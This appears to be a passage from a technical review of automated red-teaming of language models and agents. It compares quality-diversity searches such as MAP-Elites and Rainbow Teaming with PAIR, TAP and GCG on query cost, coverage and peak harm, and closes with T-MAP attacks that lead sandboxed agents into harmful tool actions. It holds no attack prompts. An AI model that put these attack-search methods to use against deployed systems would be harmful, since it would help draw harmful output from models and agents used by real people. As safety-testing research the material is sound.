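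The p-values allow for the three comparisons in each row. The large advantage in peak toxicity reported in the short paper disappeared when the methods had equal numbers of evaluations. ToxSearch-S had the lowest median peak and took longer to find toxic responses, but its prompts were somewhat more varied than those of ToxSearch. When every run of one method is paired with every run of the other, giving 49 pairings, those in which ToxSearch-S had more clusters outnumber those in which it had fewer by 28. With only seven runs of each method, this difference could still be due to chance, so the experiment neither establishes nor rules out a moderate benefit from species.

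The last column of the table compares RainbowPlus, a quality-diversity search on a fixed grid, with ToxSearch, an ordinary evolutionary search. RainbowPlus had the wider range of meanings in all 49 pairings, with no reliable loss of peak toxicity. This supports searching by category, but the two methods also write prompts differently. RainbowPlus can rewrite a whole sentence at once, while ToxSearch usually makes gradual changes to an existing one. Shelar and Desell think this difference partly explains the wider range, and add that 1,000 evaluations may be too few for gradual changes to accumulate.

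RainbowPlus and ToxSearch-S each score higher on one measure of variety because the measures depend on different properties of the prompts. Fifty prompts scattered evenly over many subjects have a large average distance between them but may form no clusters. Ten groups of five similar prompts form ten clusters, even if the groups are fairly close together. A developer looking for unfamiliar failures would probably prefer the scattered set, while one who wants several examples of each failure for training might prefer the groups.

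Both measures also depend on the 50 most toxic prompts being toxic enough to matter. If the scores resembled those in the short paper, the fiftieth most toxic of 1,000 prompts would have scored only about 0.3. Some of the variety may therefore come from prompts that few people would call harmful.

### Counting species

The number of species can change for reasons unrelated to the target, so it is not a reliable count of the hazards a search has found. Shelar and Desell ran ToxSearch-S with the same target and budget on one process and on four parallel processes. The seven single-process runs ended with 14 to 34 species (median 19), and the four-process runs ended with 27 to 52 (median 40). Parallel processes return prompts in a different order, and this alone seems to have split the prompts into more species. The highest toxicity did not reliably change.

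The weights in the distance formula matter just as much. Shelar and Desell grouped 100 starting prompts by the prompts' meaning and the responses' toxicity profile, varying the weights on each.

| Weight on meaning | Weight on responses | Species formed | Prompts left without a species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 12 |
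| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |

The number of species ranged from none to ten, even though the prompts and responses were the same in every row. The team chose 0.7 and 0.3, a reasonable middle setting that gives seven species, but nothing about the target makes seven the correct number. A fair comparison between two searches has to sort both sets of prompts by the same rule after the searches end, as the follow-up did with its clusters.

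### Estimating what every search missed

In all of these experiments, the researchers counted the failures that the searches found but did not know how many existed. The best way to find out is to sample the space independently, without steering toward failures, and check how many of the sampled failures the search had also found. This is easier in a simulator, where a tester can run many random trials. Samvelyan and colleagues trace their method partly to quality-diversity searches for simulated environments in which automated systems behave badly, including systems that share control with a person.

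Random prompts could play the same role for a language model. On Llama-3-8B, they produced harmful responses in 30 cells. If MAP-Elites had found 29 of those cells and PAIR 20, that would be good evidence that MAP-Elites had missed fewer failures, at least among those that ordinary prompts trigger. On GPT-OSS-20B, random prompts found only three harmful cells, which is too few to compare the methods. A model that is harder to break needs a much larger random sample, and random sampling is least useful for rare failures, which are often the ones a tester most wants to find.

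Two searches can also check each other, by a method that ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose the first search finds 40 harmful cells, the second finds 30, and 20 cells appear on both lists. The second search found half of the first one's cells. If it found half of all harmful cells too, the total is about 60. In general, the estimate is

total ≈ (cells found by the first × cells found by the second) / cells found by both.

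The formula assumes the searches are independent. In practice, both will tend to find the easiest failures, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. It is better to treat the result as a rough minimum.

On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites found 146 harmful cells and PAIR found 73. If MAP-Elites also found all 73 of PAIR's cells, the estimated total is 146 and PAIR added nothing. If the two searches shared only 40 cells, the estimated total is about 266, of which they found 179 together. Munshi and colleagues don't report the overlap, so their tables can't show whether running PAIR after MAP-Elites would find any new harmful cells.

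## Which finds the worst single failure?

A tester who wants only the most harmful result may still do better with a quality-diversity search, because a search that always follows the score can get stuck. There are clear examples of this in simulated robots and two mathematical problems. But if the score rises steadily toward the worst failure, a single-objective optimizer should reach it with fewer queries. Experiments on language models have not settled which situation is more common, partly because the methods often tied at the highest score they could reach.

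### When the score leads to a dead end

A search problem is *deceptive* if following the score leads away from the best candidate. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer has to push both fingers further in before they can come out.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can complete a simulated break-in, and the judge gives points for every machine the agent contacts. Contacting many machines sets off an alarm that ends the run. An optimizer will keep refining this noisy approach because it earns more points than a quiet one, even if only the quiet one can succeed. An archive with separate cells for noisy and quiet approaches would keep both.

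Lehman and Stanley studied deception by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. They compared three ways of choosing which networks to copy and alter. Objective search favored robots that finished the shortest straight-line distance from the goal. *Novelty search* ignored the goal and favored robots that finished far from where others had finished. The third method gave every robot a random score. The table shows how many runs reached the goal.

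| Maze | Novelty search | Objective search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, dead ends bring the robot close to the goal, while the real route first takes it much farther away. Objective search succeeded in only three runs (four, according to a later passage in the paper), no better than a search using random scores. Novelty search succeeded in all but one run, after about 35,000 evaluations on average. Both methods always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations and objective search needed 56,334.

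Novelty search has no fitness score, so it is not a quality-diversity search. The maze experiment shows that variety can get a search past a dead end, but it did not test MAP-Elites.

The choice of descriptor mattered too. Lehman and Stanley repeated the hard maze with finishing positions rounded to the squares of a grid, and even with only four squares, novelty search still solved the maze consistently. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end can be as far from the goal as one on the right route, so this descriptor treats them as the same. For a hazard search, this suggests that coarse categories may be enough if they separate approaches that work differently. Sorting prompts by how harmful their responses are would probably not help much.

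### MAP-Elites as an optimizer

Mouret and Clune claimed in 2015 that MAP-Elites often finds a better single solution than an ordinary optimizer. In the first of two experiments that tested this, they evolved neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Over 20 runs of each method, the best network from MAP-Elites was reliably better than the best from an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. They think the ordinary algorithm did worse because the problem is deceptive and nothing kept its candidates varied.

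They also traced the ancestry of some of the final elites. Most elites had a parent from a nearby part of the map. Over many generations, though, their lineages had often crossed long distances, by routes that a search confined to one region would have missed.

In their second experiment, Mouret and Clune evolved soft robots to travel as far as possible in ten simulated seconds. The median distance for the best robot in each run was higher with MAP-Elites than with the optimizer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only eight of the ten MAP-Elites runs and seven of the ten optimizer runs had finished in time for the paper. In the cells it filled, the optimizer came closer than MAP-Elites to the best robot that any run had found for each cell. Mouret and Clune suggest that this was because MAP-Elites had spread its evaluations over far more cells, and that it might catch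 up in a longer run.

They planned to redo all the experiments and asked readers not to "conclude anything for certain yet". The results are one clear win and one tie against a basic optimizer.

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) prove in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* that the advantage can be real. They compare MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a fixed number of candidates, alters a copy of one at random, and replaces the worst candidate with the altered copy if the copy is better. Both algorithms start with the same number of random candidates, alter them in the same way, and can hold the same number. They differ only in that a new candidate competes with the elite in its own cell in MAP-Elites and with the worst candidate overall in the other algorithm.

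A small case of one of their examples has 11 points on the left and 19 on the right, with a line from every left point to every right point, which makes 209 lines. The task is to choose at most 11 points that touch as many lines as possible. The best choice is all 11 points on the left, which touch every line. A candidate with 11 points on the right touches only 121.

| Right points swapped for left points | Lines touched |
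|---|---|
| 0 | 121 |
| 1 | 119 |
| 2 | 119 |
| 3 | 121 |
| 4 | 125 |
| 11 | 209 |

The first swap makes the candidate worse, and the score doesn't rise above 121 until the fourth. Once all the optimizer's candidates are of this kind, it has to make at least four swaps in a single step to improve. The mutation in the proof changes each point's status with probability 1 in 30 here, so the chance of such a step is less than one in ten million.

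MAP-Elites avoids the trap by sorting candidates by how many points they choose. The best one-point candidate chooses a left point, because a left point touches 19 lines and a right point touches 11. The search can then add left points one at a time, and each new candidate goes into a cell where the 11-point candidates can't displace it.

Qian and colleagues prove a guarantee for MAP-Elites on problems of this type, in which the searcher chooses at most k of n items. The guarantee holds when adding an item never lowers the score and the benefit of adding it never grows as the collection gets larger. MAP-Elites then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible score in an average time that grows no faster than n²(log n + k). On a family of examples like the one above, the other algorithm needs an average time that grows exponentially with n to get much past half the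 best score.

The gap is wider in the second problem, which is to cover a list of m elements at the lowest cost. MAP-Elites sorts candidates by the number of elements they cover and finds a solution that costs at most ln m + 1 times the minimum, again in reasonable average time. In one example, the other algorithm takes exponentially long on average to get below 2^(m+1)/m times the minimum. With 20 elements, those factors are about 4 and 105,000.

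However, the long average in the first problem comes from extremely rare runs. In the runs the proof considers, one initial candidate is in the trap, all the others choose too many points, and copies of the trapped candidate then replace them. Escaping the trap takes so long that these runs greatly raise the average. A typical run might do well, and so might an optimizer that restarts when it stops improving.

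The descriptors also suit the problems unusually well, because counting the chosen items creates a path of small improvements from an empty collection to a good one. Nobody has shown that harm scores for prompts have the diminishing benefits that the first proof requires, or that a grid of harms and attack styles provides such a path. The theorems therefore prove that MAP-Elites can be the better optimizer, but they don't establish that it is better for language models.

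### Removing the stepping stones

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether earlier prompts are useful stepping stones to better ones by running two reduced versions of Rainbow Teaming against Llama 2-chat 7B. The first wrote every prompt from scratch. The second altered prompts from the archive but kept them in the same cell, so a fraud prompt in slang could lead only to another fraud prompt in slang. The full method ended with a higher attack success rate than either.

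The second version is the better test of stepping stones because it only prevents the search from adapting a prompt for another cell, while the first also prevents it from improving a prompt gradually. Mouret and Clune cite a similar 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than separate searches did.

Some of the difference could also come from how the second version divides its queries. Rainbow Teaming normally favors destination cells with low fitness but chooses parents with equal probability. If the parent's cell is always the destination, low-fitness cells no longer get extra attempts.

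Reusing the archive also helped in the trivia test, where it raised mean fitness from 0.79 to 0.91. But both versions found many questions with the top score, so that result doesn't show whether reuse helps find the single best question.

The attack success rates have the same limitation. They count the cells that hold a successful prompt, so they could rise without any change in the worst response. The ablations support the mechanism that could help a search for one maximum, but they do not measure that maximum. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* choosing a MAP-Elites controller for a single-goal search after finding that it worked better in a few settings.

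### When variety wastes queries

An optimizer has the advantage when the tester has specified the harm and small improvements lead all the way to the worst response. Suppose the prompt that produces the worst response is ten improvements away from the starting prompt, and each change to the current best prompt has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the next improvement. A search that always changes its current best prompt needs about 200 queries on average.

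Now suppose MAP-Elites has 100 filled cells and chooses parents at random. If only the current best can lead to the next improvement, the search picks it on average once in 100 queries, and the average rises to 20,000. The proof by Qian and colleagues includes the same delay, since the chance of picking the right parent may be as low as one over the number of cells. The delay is worth accepting in their problems because a search that only improves on the current best gets stuck, but it has no benefit when such a search can keep improving.

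This example is the worst case for MAP-Elites, since elites in other cells may lead to improvements. A prompt that works for fraud might need only one change to work for malware. Queries spent on other cells are wasted only if those cells contain nothing useful for the harm the tester cares about.

The maze with two missing walls shows how this can happen. The robot could leave the maze and keep reaching new places outside, so novelty search did little to push it toward the way through. Novelty search succeeded in 5 percent of runs, compared with 98 percent when the walls were in place. Objective search still did no better, at 2 percent, so irrelevant variety can make novelty search fail without making objective search succeed. A search over prompts has similar freedom, because it can always find another subject or style unrelated to the hazard.

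The comparisons on language models don't show which case is more common. Rainbow Teaming beat PAIR on JailbreakBench's named harms, but probably used more queries. Shelar and Desell's small equal-budget experiment found no reliable difference in peak toxicity.

### Ties at the top of the scale

Munshi and colleagues counted harmful cells and also compared the worst single result from each method, measured as the highest score it reached in 15,000 queries.

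| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| TAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.50 | – |
| Random prompts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

All five methods tied on Llama-3-8B, and the four tested on GPT-5-Mini also tied. On GPT-OSS-20B, random prompts came within 0.03 of the maximum, a gap that the judges' inconsistency could explain. Only GCG fell well short, and it had far fewer queries than it normally uses.

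Methods that tie at 1.00 may not be equally good at finding the worst failure, because 1.00 is the top of the scale. A response that gives slightly harmful advice and one that could cause a disaster may both receive that score.

The budget makes such ties more likely. If one random prompt in 5,000 reaches the top score, 15,000 random prompts have about a 95 percent chance of including one. A more sophisticated search could find such a prompt a hundred times faster and still tie with random search.

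Munshi and colleagues also ran MAP-Elites on five other models with 3,000 queries each. The average peak was between 0.973 and 0.993 for every model, while the average number of harmful cells ranged from 71 to 146. The peak is therefore almost useless for showing how these models differ, and it would be just as poor for comparing two good searches on the same model.

The ties at 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini need a different explanation, since 0.50 is only halfway up the scale. Disagreement between the two judges could produce them, but so could the scoring method. The published settings give equal weight to the judges' votes of safe or unsafe and to the average of their probabilities. If the final score is the average of these two numbers, a response that both judges vote safe can't score above 0.50.

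To reach 0.50 in this way, a response would need a probability of 1 even though both judges voted safe. That makes little sense if the number is the probability of harm, but it would make sense if the program recorded the judges' confidence in their verdicts. A response that the judges confidently voted safe would then score close to 0.50, which would also fit the average of 0.47 on this target. The search's score would then have been deceptive, because among responses that both judges voted safe, the most clearly harmless would have the highest fitness. The judges' original outputs would show whether this conjecture is correct.

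A fairer test would run each method several times and record how many queries it needs to first reach the top score. If responses with the top score differ in severity, a judge that compares them in pairs could still rank them. The tester should also rerun each method's best prompt many times, because the highest of 15,000 scores may come from one lucky response or a mistake by the judge.

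## What does an evaluation cost, and how should a budget be divided?

Giving two methods the same number of queries equalizes only how many times they run the target. Methods also differ in how many other calls they make, which can change which one is cheaper. Testers who know what an evaluation costs must still decide how many evaluations to run for each cell.

### Counting the calls

Samvelyan and colleagues measure the cost of Rainbow Teaming in language-model calls, because prices depend on the hardware, the models and the text length. Each iteration makes seven calls: two to the mutator (one for each feature of the grid), one to the target and four to the judge. A run of 2,000 iterations therefore makes 14,000 calls, each of which handles a batch of prompts. The paper gives the usual batch size as 16 in its cost analysis and 32 in its table of settings, so a run creates 32,000 to 64,000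 candidates, or 320 to 640 for each of the 100 cells.

The similarity filter then removes about 24 percent of the candidates before they reach the target. At a batch size of 16, that leaves about 24,300 target runs. Counting each prompt separately, the search also makes 64,000 mutator calls and about 97,300 judge calls, or about 6.6 other calls per target run. More than half of all the calls go to the judge. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that the search would need much less compute if the judge were accurate enough to need only one call. That would cut the total, including the target run itself, from 7.6 calls per target run to 4.6.

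The other methods can be counted from their loops, assuming one call for each step.

| Method | Writing and checking the candidate | Finding its cell | Running the target | Scoring the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PAIR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| MAP-Elites, as run by Munshi and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| TAP, if it discards half its rewrites | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
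| Rainbow Teaming | 2.6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7.6 |

GCG uses the least compute per query because it calculates its score from the target's own probabilities, but it needs about 256,000 queries for one harmful request. TAP makes two rewrites and two relevance checks for each prompt it sends to the target. Munshi and colleagues would need 23 calls per evaluation instead of 5 if each judge scored the ten categories of harm in separate calls.

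### How the unit changes the ranking

Munshi and colleagues reported that MAP-Elites found 370 harmful cells on Llama-3-8B and PAIR found 291, each with 15,000 queries. The table below divides the cost of each search by the number of harmful cells it found. The prices are invented, and every call except the target run costs one cent.

| Cost per harmful cell | MAP-Elites | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Target runs | 41 | 52 |
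| Model calls | 203 | 155 |
| Money, if a target run costs $0.001 | $1.66 | $1.08 |
| Money, if a target run costs $1 | $42 | $53 |

MAP-Elites needs fewer target runs than PAIR but more calls. It is cheaper only if a target run costs more than about 5.4 times as much as one of the other calls. A target run probably cost less than that in this experiment, because the target was a small open model and the judges were GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two much larger commercial models. A target run is more likely to cost that much when the target is an agent that works for a long time on each task.

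PAIR's advantage in calls largely disappears if the tester wants a map, because the tester must then sort PAIR's prompts into cells. The table leaves out the calls for sorting, and its figure for PAIR holds only if PAIR would have found the same cells with its own single judge. With one extra call per prompt for sorting, PAIR needs 206 calls per harmful cell, about the same as MAP-Elites.

On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites found twice as many harmful cells as PAIR and also used fewer calls per harmful cell (514 compared with 616). A large lead can remain when methods are compared by calls instead of target runs, but a lead of a quarter, as on Llama-3-8B, may not. Comparisons of search methods are therefore more useful if they report target runs and other calls separately, so that readers can apply their own prices.

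### Dividing the queries among cells

Suppose each query in cell i has a chance pᵢ of drawing out a harmful response, and the tester spends nᵢ queries there. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − pᵢ) multiplied by itself nᵢ times, so the expected number of cells with at least one success is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ], over all cells i.

An evaluation might have a budget of 400 queries for four cells, whose chances of success per query are 0.20, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. If each cell gets 100 queries, the chances of at least one success are almost 100 percent, 99.4 percent, 63.4 percent and 9.5 percent, so the expected number of cells with a success is 2.72.

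| Division of 400 queries | Expected cells with a success | Chance of a success in the rarest cell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in each cell | 2.72 | 9.5% |
| All 400 in the rarest cell | 0.33 | 33% |
| 24, 78, 235 and 63 | 2.94 | 6.1% |
| Take turns, and leave each cell after its first success | 3.1 | 25% |

The third row is the best fixed division for finding as many cells as possible. It gives most of its queries to the cell with a 1 percent chance, because the two easier cells need few and queries to the rarest cell seldom succeed. A tester who cares mainly about the rarest hazard would choose a different division. Even spending the whole budget on that hazard will probably not find it, since a 95 percent chance of finding it takes about 3,000 queries.

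Taking turns (the last row) does better than the equal split on both measures, and the tester doesn't need to know any of the chances in advance. On average, the easiest cell needs five queries and the next needs 20, so the equal split wastes about 175 queries on cells where it has already succeeded. Taking turns uses those queries on the two harder cells.

All these figures depend on the assumption that queries are independent, meaning that the chance of success in a cell stays the same whatever happened earlier. Real searches break this assumption in two ways. If the mutator keeps producing near-copies of one prompt, 100 queries may give little more information than one, and the formula overestimates the chance of success. Stepping stones can make the formula's estimate too low, because a success in one cell can raise the chance in another.

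For example, suppose a prompt that works in the 0.05 cell can be adapted for the rarest cell, where it raises the chance of success per query from 0.001 to 0.005. A tester could use 100 queries on the easier cell and the other 300 on the rarest. The chance of a success in the rarest cell would then be about 77 percent, compared with 33 percent if all 400 were used there directly. A rise to only 0.0014 would be enough for the split to do better. The size of the rise has to be measured for each target and mutator.

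### The cost of adding features

The number of cells in a grid is the product of the number of values on each axis. Ten types of harm and ten styles of attack make 100 cells, and adding ten languages as a third axis would make 1,000. With a budget of 15,000 queries, that would reduce the average from 150 queries per cell to 15. In the trivia test by Samvelyan and colleagues, ten topics and ten question lengths made 100 combinations, and a third axis of four question words raised that to 400.

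Munshi and colleagues note that their method extends to more than two scales. But a third scale with 25 steps would turn their 625 cells into 15,625, and their 15,000 queries would no longer be enough to visit each cell once.

Even with fewer cells, a search that can't choose where its candidates land needs many more queries than there are cells. If every candidate is equally likely to land in each of N cells, the average number needed to fill them all is

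N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N).

Mathematicians call this the coupon-collector problem, after a shopper who collects a full set of coupons by buying packets at random. It takes about 519 draws to fill 100 cells, 4,385 to fill 625, and 160,000 to fill 15,625. The last cells take most of the draws. Of the 519, about 226 fill the first 90 cells and 293 fill the last ten.

Real searches do worse because prompts aren't spread evenly across the cells. In the experiment by Munshi and colleagues, MAP-Elites had more than three times as many draws as the 4,385 above, and still left at least 28 percent of the cells empty on every target.

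The formula also counts harmless candidates. If one in 20 candidates succeeds, regardless of cell, a search whose candidates land in random cells needs about 10,400 queries on average to get a success in all 100 cells. A search that can choose the cell, and leaves it after the first success, needs an average of 100 × 20 = 2,000. This is a strong reason to name the cell in the mutator's instructions, as Rainbow Teaming does, as long as the mutator follows them.

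### What runtime analysis adds

Runtime analysis is the mathematical study of how many evaluations an algorithm needs as a problem grows. Nikfarjam, Do and Neumann (2022) describe their *Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for the Knapsack Problem* as a first runtime analysis of quality-diversity search. They studied the problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, and showed that the search finds the best packing in an average time that depends on both the number of items and the size of the numbers in the problem.

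Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, asked more generally how long a simple version of MAP-Elites takes to fill its grid. Their candidates are strings of n binary digits, and the descriptor is the number of ones, which gives n + 1 cells. The algorithm alters an elite by flipping each digit with a probability of about 1/n.

The average time to fill every cell provably grows no faster than n² log n, whatever the fitness function. To get from a string with i ones to one with i − 1, the algorithm has to pick the string with i ones as the parent, which has a chance of at least 1 in n + 1, and then flip one of its ones and nothing else, which has a chance proportional to i/n. The average wait is therefore at most proportional to n²/i, and adding these waits over all i gives n² log n.

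For n = 99, or 100 cells, their bound is about 277,000 evaluations, compared with 519 if each evaluation landed in a cell chosen uniformly at random. The bound is loose because it adds the times needed to reach each end of the grid, although the search works toward both at once. Even so, filling a grid can take many evaluations when the search can reach the extreme cells only by small steps. A language model asked for a prompt of a certain kind can skip most of those steps, so the figure does not apply directly to red-teaming.

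A coarser grid has fewer cells to fill, but Bossek and Sudholt show that filling them can take far more queries. Suppose fitness is the number of ones in a string, and each cell covers a range of five counts, so that strings with five to nine ones share a cell. The elite in that cell soon has nine ones. To reach the next cell, for strings with zero to four ones, the algorithm has to flip five of them at once. A string with five ones would need only one flip, but the algorithm has discarded it as less fit.

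Without constant factors, the formulas give about 45,000 evaluations for 100 cells of width one, 163,000 for 50 cells of width two, and 1.5 billion for 20 cells of width five. A hazard grid that puts role play and claimed authority in one column could lose useful prompts in the same way, because it discards the weaker of the two prompts even if only that one could be adapted for the next harm. This would be much less of a problem for a mutator that rewrites whole prompts than for one that flips digits.

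Filling a cell is also much easier than finding the best candidate in it. The middle cell of the grid contains a huge number of strings. If only one of them is very fit and the others provide no information about where it is, the search can take exponentially long to find it. A tester therefore can't use a general bound on coverage time to work out how long it takes to find the worst failure of each kind.

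The analysis also bounds how much keeping a map can slow the search when the tester wants only one result. On problems where changing any zero to a one always raises fitness, a simple local search finds the best string in an average time of order n log n. The guarantee for the quality-diversity search is n² log n, because it chooses parents from up to n + 1 cells. But some ordinary evolutionary algorithms with a high mutation rate take exponentially long on certain problems of this kind, so keeping a map can also save time.

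### Moving queries while the search runs

Testers don't know the success chances in advance, so a good division of the budget has to respond to results. Rainbow Teaming does this by favoring weak cells. In the four-cell example, this rule would soon move queries out of the two easy cells, but it could then send nearly all the remaining queries to a cell that never succeeds.

A limit on attempts without progress, like the one in ToxSearch-S, prevents this. The limit has to be high if rare failures matter. With a limit of 100 queries, the search would have a 37 percent chance of giving up before its first success in the cell where each query has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and about a 90 percent chance in the rarest cell. Another option is to divide part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, equally among all unsolved cells and use the adaptive rule to allocate the rest.

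Ending the search of a cell at its first success suits a tester who wants to count kinds of failure, but not one who wants the worst failure of each kind, since the first success is rarely the most harmful. It also makes each decision to stop depend on one response, so the search should use a few queries to repeat the successful prompt before leaving the cell.

Some descriptors also make it possible to skip part of an evaluation. Munshi and colleagues rate the prompt, not the response, so their program can compute a candidate's cell before running the target. It could drop a candidate headed for a solved cell and skip the target run and both judge calls, three of the five calls in an evaluation. This doesn't work with a descriptor based on the target's response, because the target has to run first.

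### Predicting results with a cheap model

A search can also use fewer queries by predicting which candidates are worth evaluating. Engineers call the predictor, which takes little compute to run, a *surrogate*. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2017) combined a surrogate with MAP-Elites in a method called SAIL and tested it on the cross-sections of aircraft wings. Fitness mainly rewarded low drag, with penalties for losing lift or changing the area, and the 25-by-25 grid sorted designs by the height and position of their highest point.

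SAIL uses a Gaussian process as its surrogate, a statistical model that predicts a value for each untested design and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

1. Run the simulator on 50 varied designs and fit the surrogate to the results.
2. Run MAP-Elites on the surrogate instead of the simulator, with an optimistic score equal to the predicted value plus a multiple of the uncertainty.
3. Take ten designs from different parts of the resulting map, run the simulator on them, and refit the surrogate.
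4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
5. Run MAP-Elites on the surrogate once more, using only the predicted values, to produce the final map.

The optimistic score makes the search test designs that the surrogate predicts will perform well and designs for which its predictions are uncertain. With 1,000 simulator runs, SAIL produced better designs than ordinary MAP-Elites did with 100,000. In nearly half the cells, SAIL's designs were within 5 percent of the best that Gaier and colleagues found by running a separate optimizer in each cell, which took about 11.5 million simulator runs.

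SAIL used 99 percent fewer simulator runs than MAP-Elites but only about 14 percent less computing time, with one SAIL run taking 12 hours and one MAP-Elites run taking 14. Fitting the surrogate and searching it used most of the time that SAIL saved on simulation. *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2018), the extended version of the paper, describes the wing test as not truly demanding for modern computers. With a simulator that took an hour per run, the same reduction in runs would have saved years of computing.

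The wing problem was also well suited to prediction. Ten numbers described each design, and two of them were the features of the grid, so the program knew every design's cell without running the simulator. Kent, Gaier and colleagues (2023), in *BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search*, removed the second condition by predicting the descriptors as well as the fitness. For each candidate, BOP-Elites calculates

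Σ P(candidate lands in cell r) × (expected improvement over the elite in cell r), over all cells r,

and runs the candidate with the highest total. An empty cell counts as having an elite with a fitness of zero. Suppose two candidates each have a predicted fitness of 0.5, with no uncertainty. One will certainly land in a cell whose elite scores 0.4, so its expected improvement is 0.1. The other has a 70 percent chance of landing in a cell whose elite scores 0.8, where it would be useless, and a 30 percent chance of landing in an empty cell, where it would add 0.5. Its expected improvement is 0.15, so BOP-Elites runs it first.

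Kent and colleagues report that BOP-Elites significantly outperformed the other methods they tested. They used budgets of 1,000 evaluations for a grid of 100 cells and 1,250 for grids of 625 and 2,500 cells. They deliberately included the largest grid as a failure case, since it had twice as many cells as evaluations. They also had to correct for cells that no candidate can reach. The search overvalues candidates near the border of such a cell because they seem to have a good chance of filling it. They therefore ignore cells that a candidate is unlikely to reach, and the cutoff becomes stricter as the surrogate improves.

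Their method assumes that the same candidate always gets the same result, but a language model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. They say adapting the method to noisy results would be straightforward. The number of parameters is a harder limit, because they treat problems with more than about 20 as high-dimensional and list only ordinary MAP-Elites as suitable for them. A prompt has no short list of parameters, and the numerical representations that language models use for text usually have hundreds of dimensions.

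### Surrogates for prompts

In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) worked around this difficulty by choosing prompts from a fixed pool. One pool contained a million prompts written by a language model. A Gaussian process used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning to predict how offensive the target's response would be. The program then chose prompts with a high expected improvement, after subtracting a penalty for wording that resembled earlier successes. Another version also replaced individual words in the chosen prompts.

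Within a limit of 20,000 queries on the million-prompt pool, the word-replacing version found more than three times as many failures as the methods it was compared with, and the failures were more varied in wording. The target was BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot from 2020, and a failure was an offensive reply. Later methods such as RainbowPlus and ToxSearch-S run the target on every candidate that passes their filters, so their results don't show whether prediction would save as many queries on recent models.

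Lee and colleagues also had to limit the computation the surrogate needed. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, so fitting twice as many takes about eight times as long. They therefore fitted it to a varied subset of the results and chose prompts in batches. They also gave the surrogate a classifier's rating of how offensive each prompt was, which takes almost no computation to obtain. This rating was a useful but weak predictor of how offensive the response would be, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.46 in four pools.

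The reduction in target runs also overstates the reduction in total calls when each candidate takes several calls to write. Suppose a predictor rejects half of Rainbow Teaming's candidates but keeps 90 percent of those that would have succeeded. If we ignore the similarity filter, target runs per success fall by 44 percent, but total calls per success fall by only 29 percent, because the mutator still makes two calls for every candidate, including those the predictor rejects.

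The 10 percent of successes that the predictor misses may also be the most important ones. A predictor trained on known failures recognizes prompts that resemble them, so it is most likely to reject prompts that cause new kinds of failure. The uncertainty term in SAIL partly protects against this by directing some evaluations to unfamiliar designs. A tester using a simpler predictor can get similar protection by running a random sample of the rejected prompts, which also gives an estimate of how many failures the predictor misses.

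## Do the results hold for agents and for dangerous capabilities?

In a 2026 experiment on agents, searches that reused prompts across the cells of an archive found more harmful actions than a search that worked on each cell separately. Most of the advantage appeared only when the search also learned from what the agent had done in earlier runs. There is much less evidence on dangerous capabilities. Researchers have used archives to discover what models can do and to build better agents, but on ordinary tasks such as fixing software.

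### What changes when the target uses tools

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a web browser or an email account. Each query to an agent is a whole run. The agent reads the prompt, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it stops or reaches a step limit.

A run can succeed in part. *T-MAP* (2026), which presents a version of MAP-Elites for red-teaming agents, sorts runs into four levels.

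| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| Refused | The agent called no tools |
| Error | The agent called tools, but the calls failed |
| Weak success | Some calls worked, but the agent missed a critical step |
| Realized | The agent completed the harmful action |

The result also depends on the software around the model. With the same agent and search, 84 percent of the final prompts led to a realized attack when the agent worked with a file system, but 38 percent did when it worked with a web browser. A developer could lower either figure by changing a permission, without making the model safer. The experiments ran in sandboxes, and the same prompts might be less effective in real products, which often check permissions or ask the user to confirm an action.

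### How T-MAP learns from a run

T-MAP uses a grid of eight types of harm and eight styles of attack. It starts by writing one prompt for each of the 64 cells, so coverage is 100 percent before the search begins and can't be used to compare methods. Each iteration then works as follows.

1. Draw a destination cell, with every cell equally likely, and a parent from the cells whose elite got past a refusal.
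2. Have a language model read the parent's run and note what seemed to help. Have it also read the run of the destination's current elite and note what went wrong.
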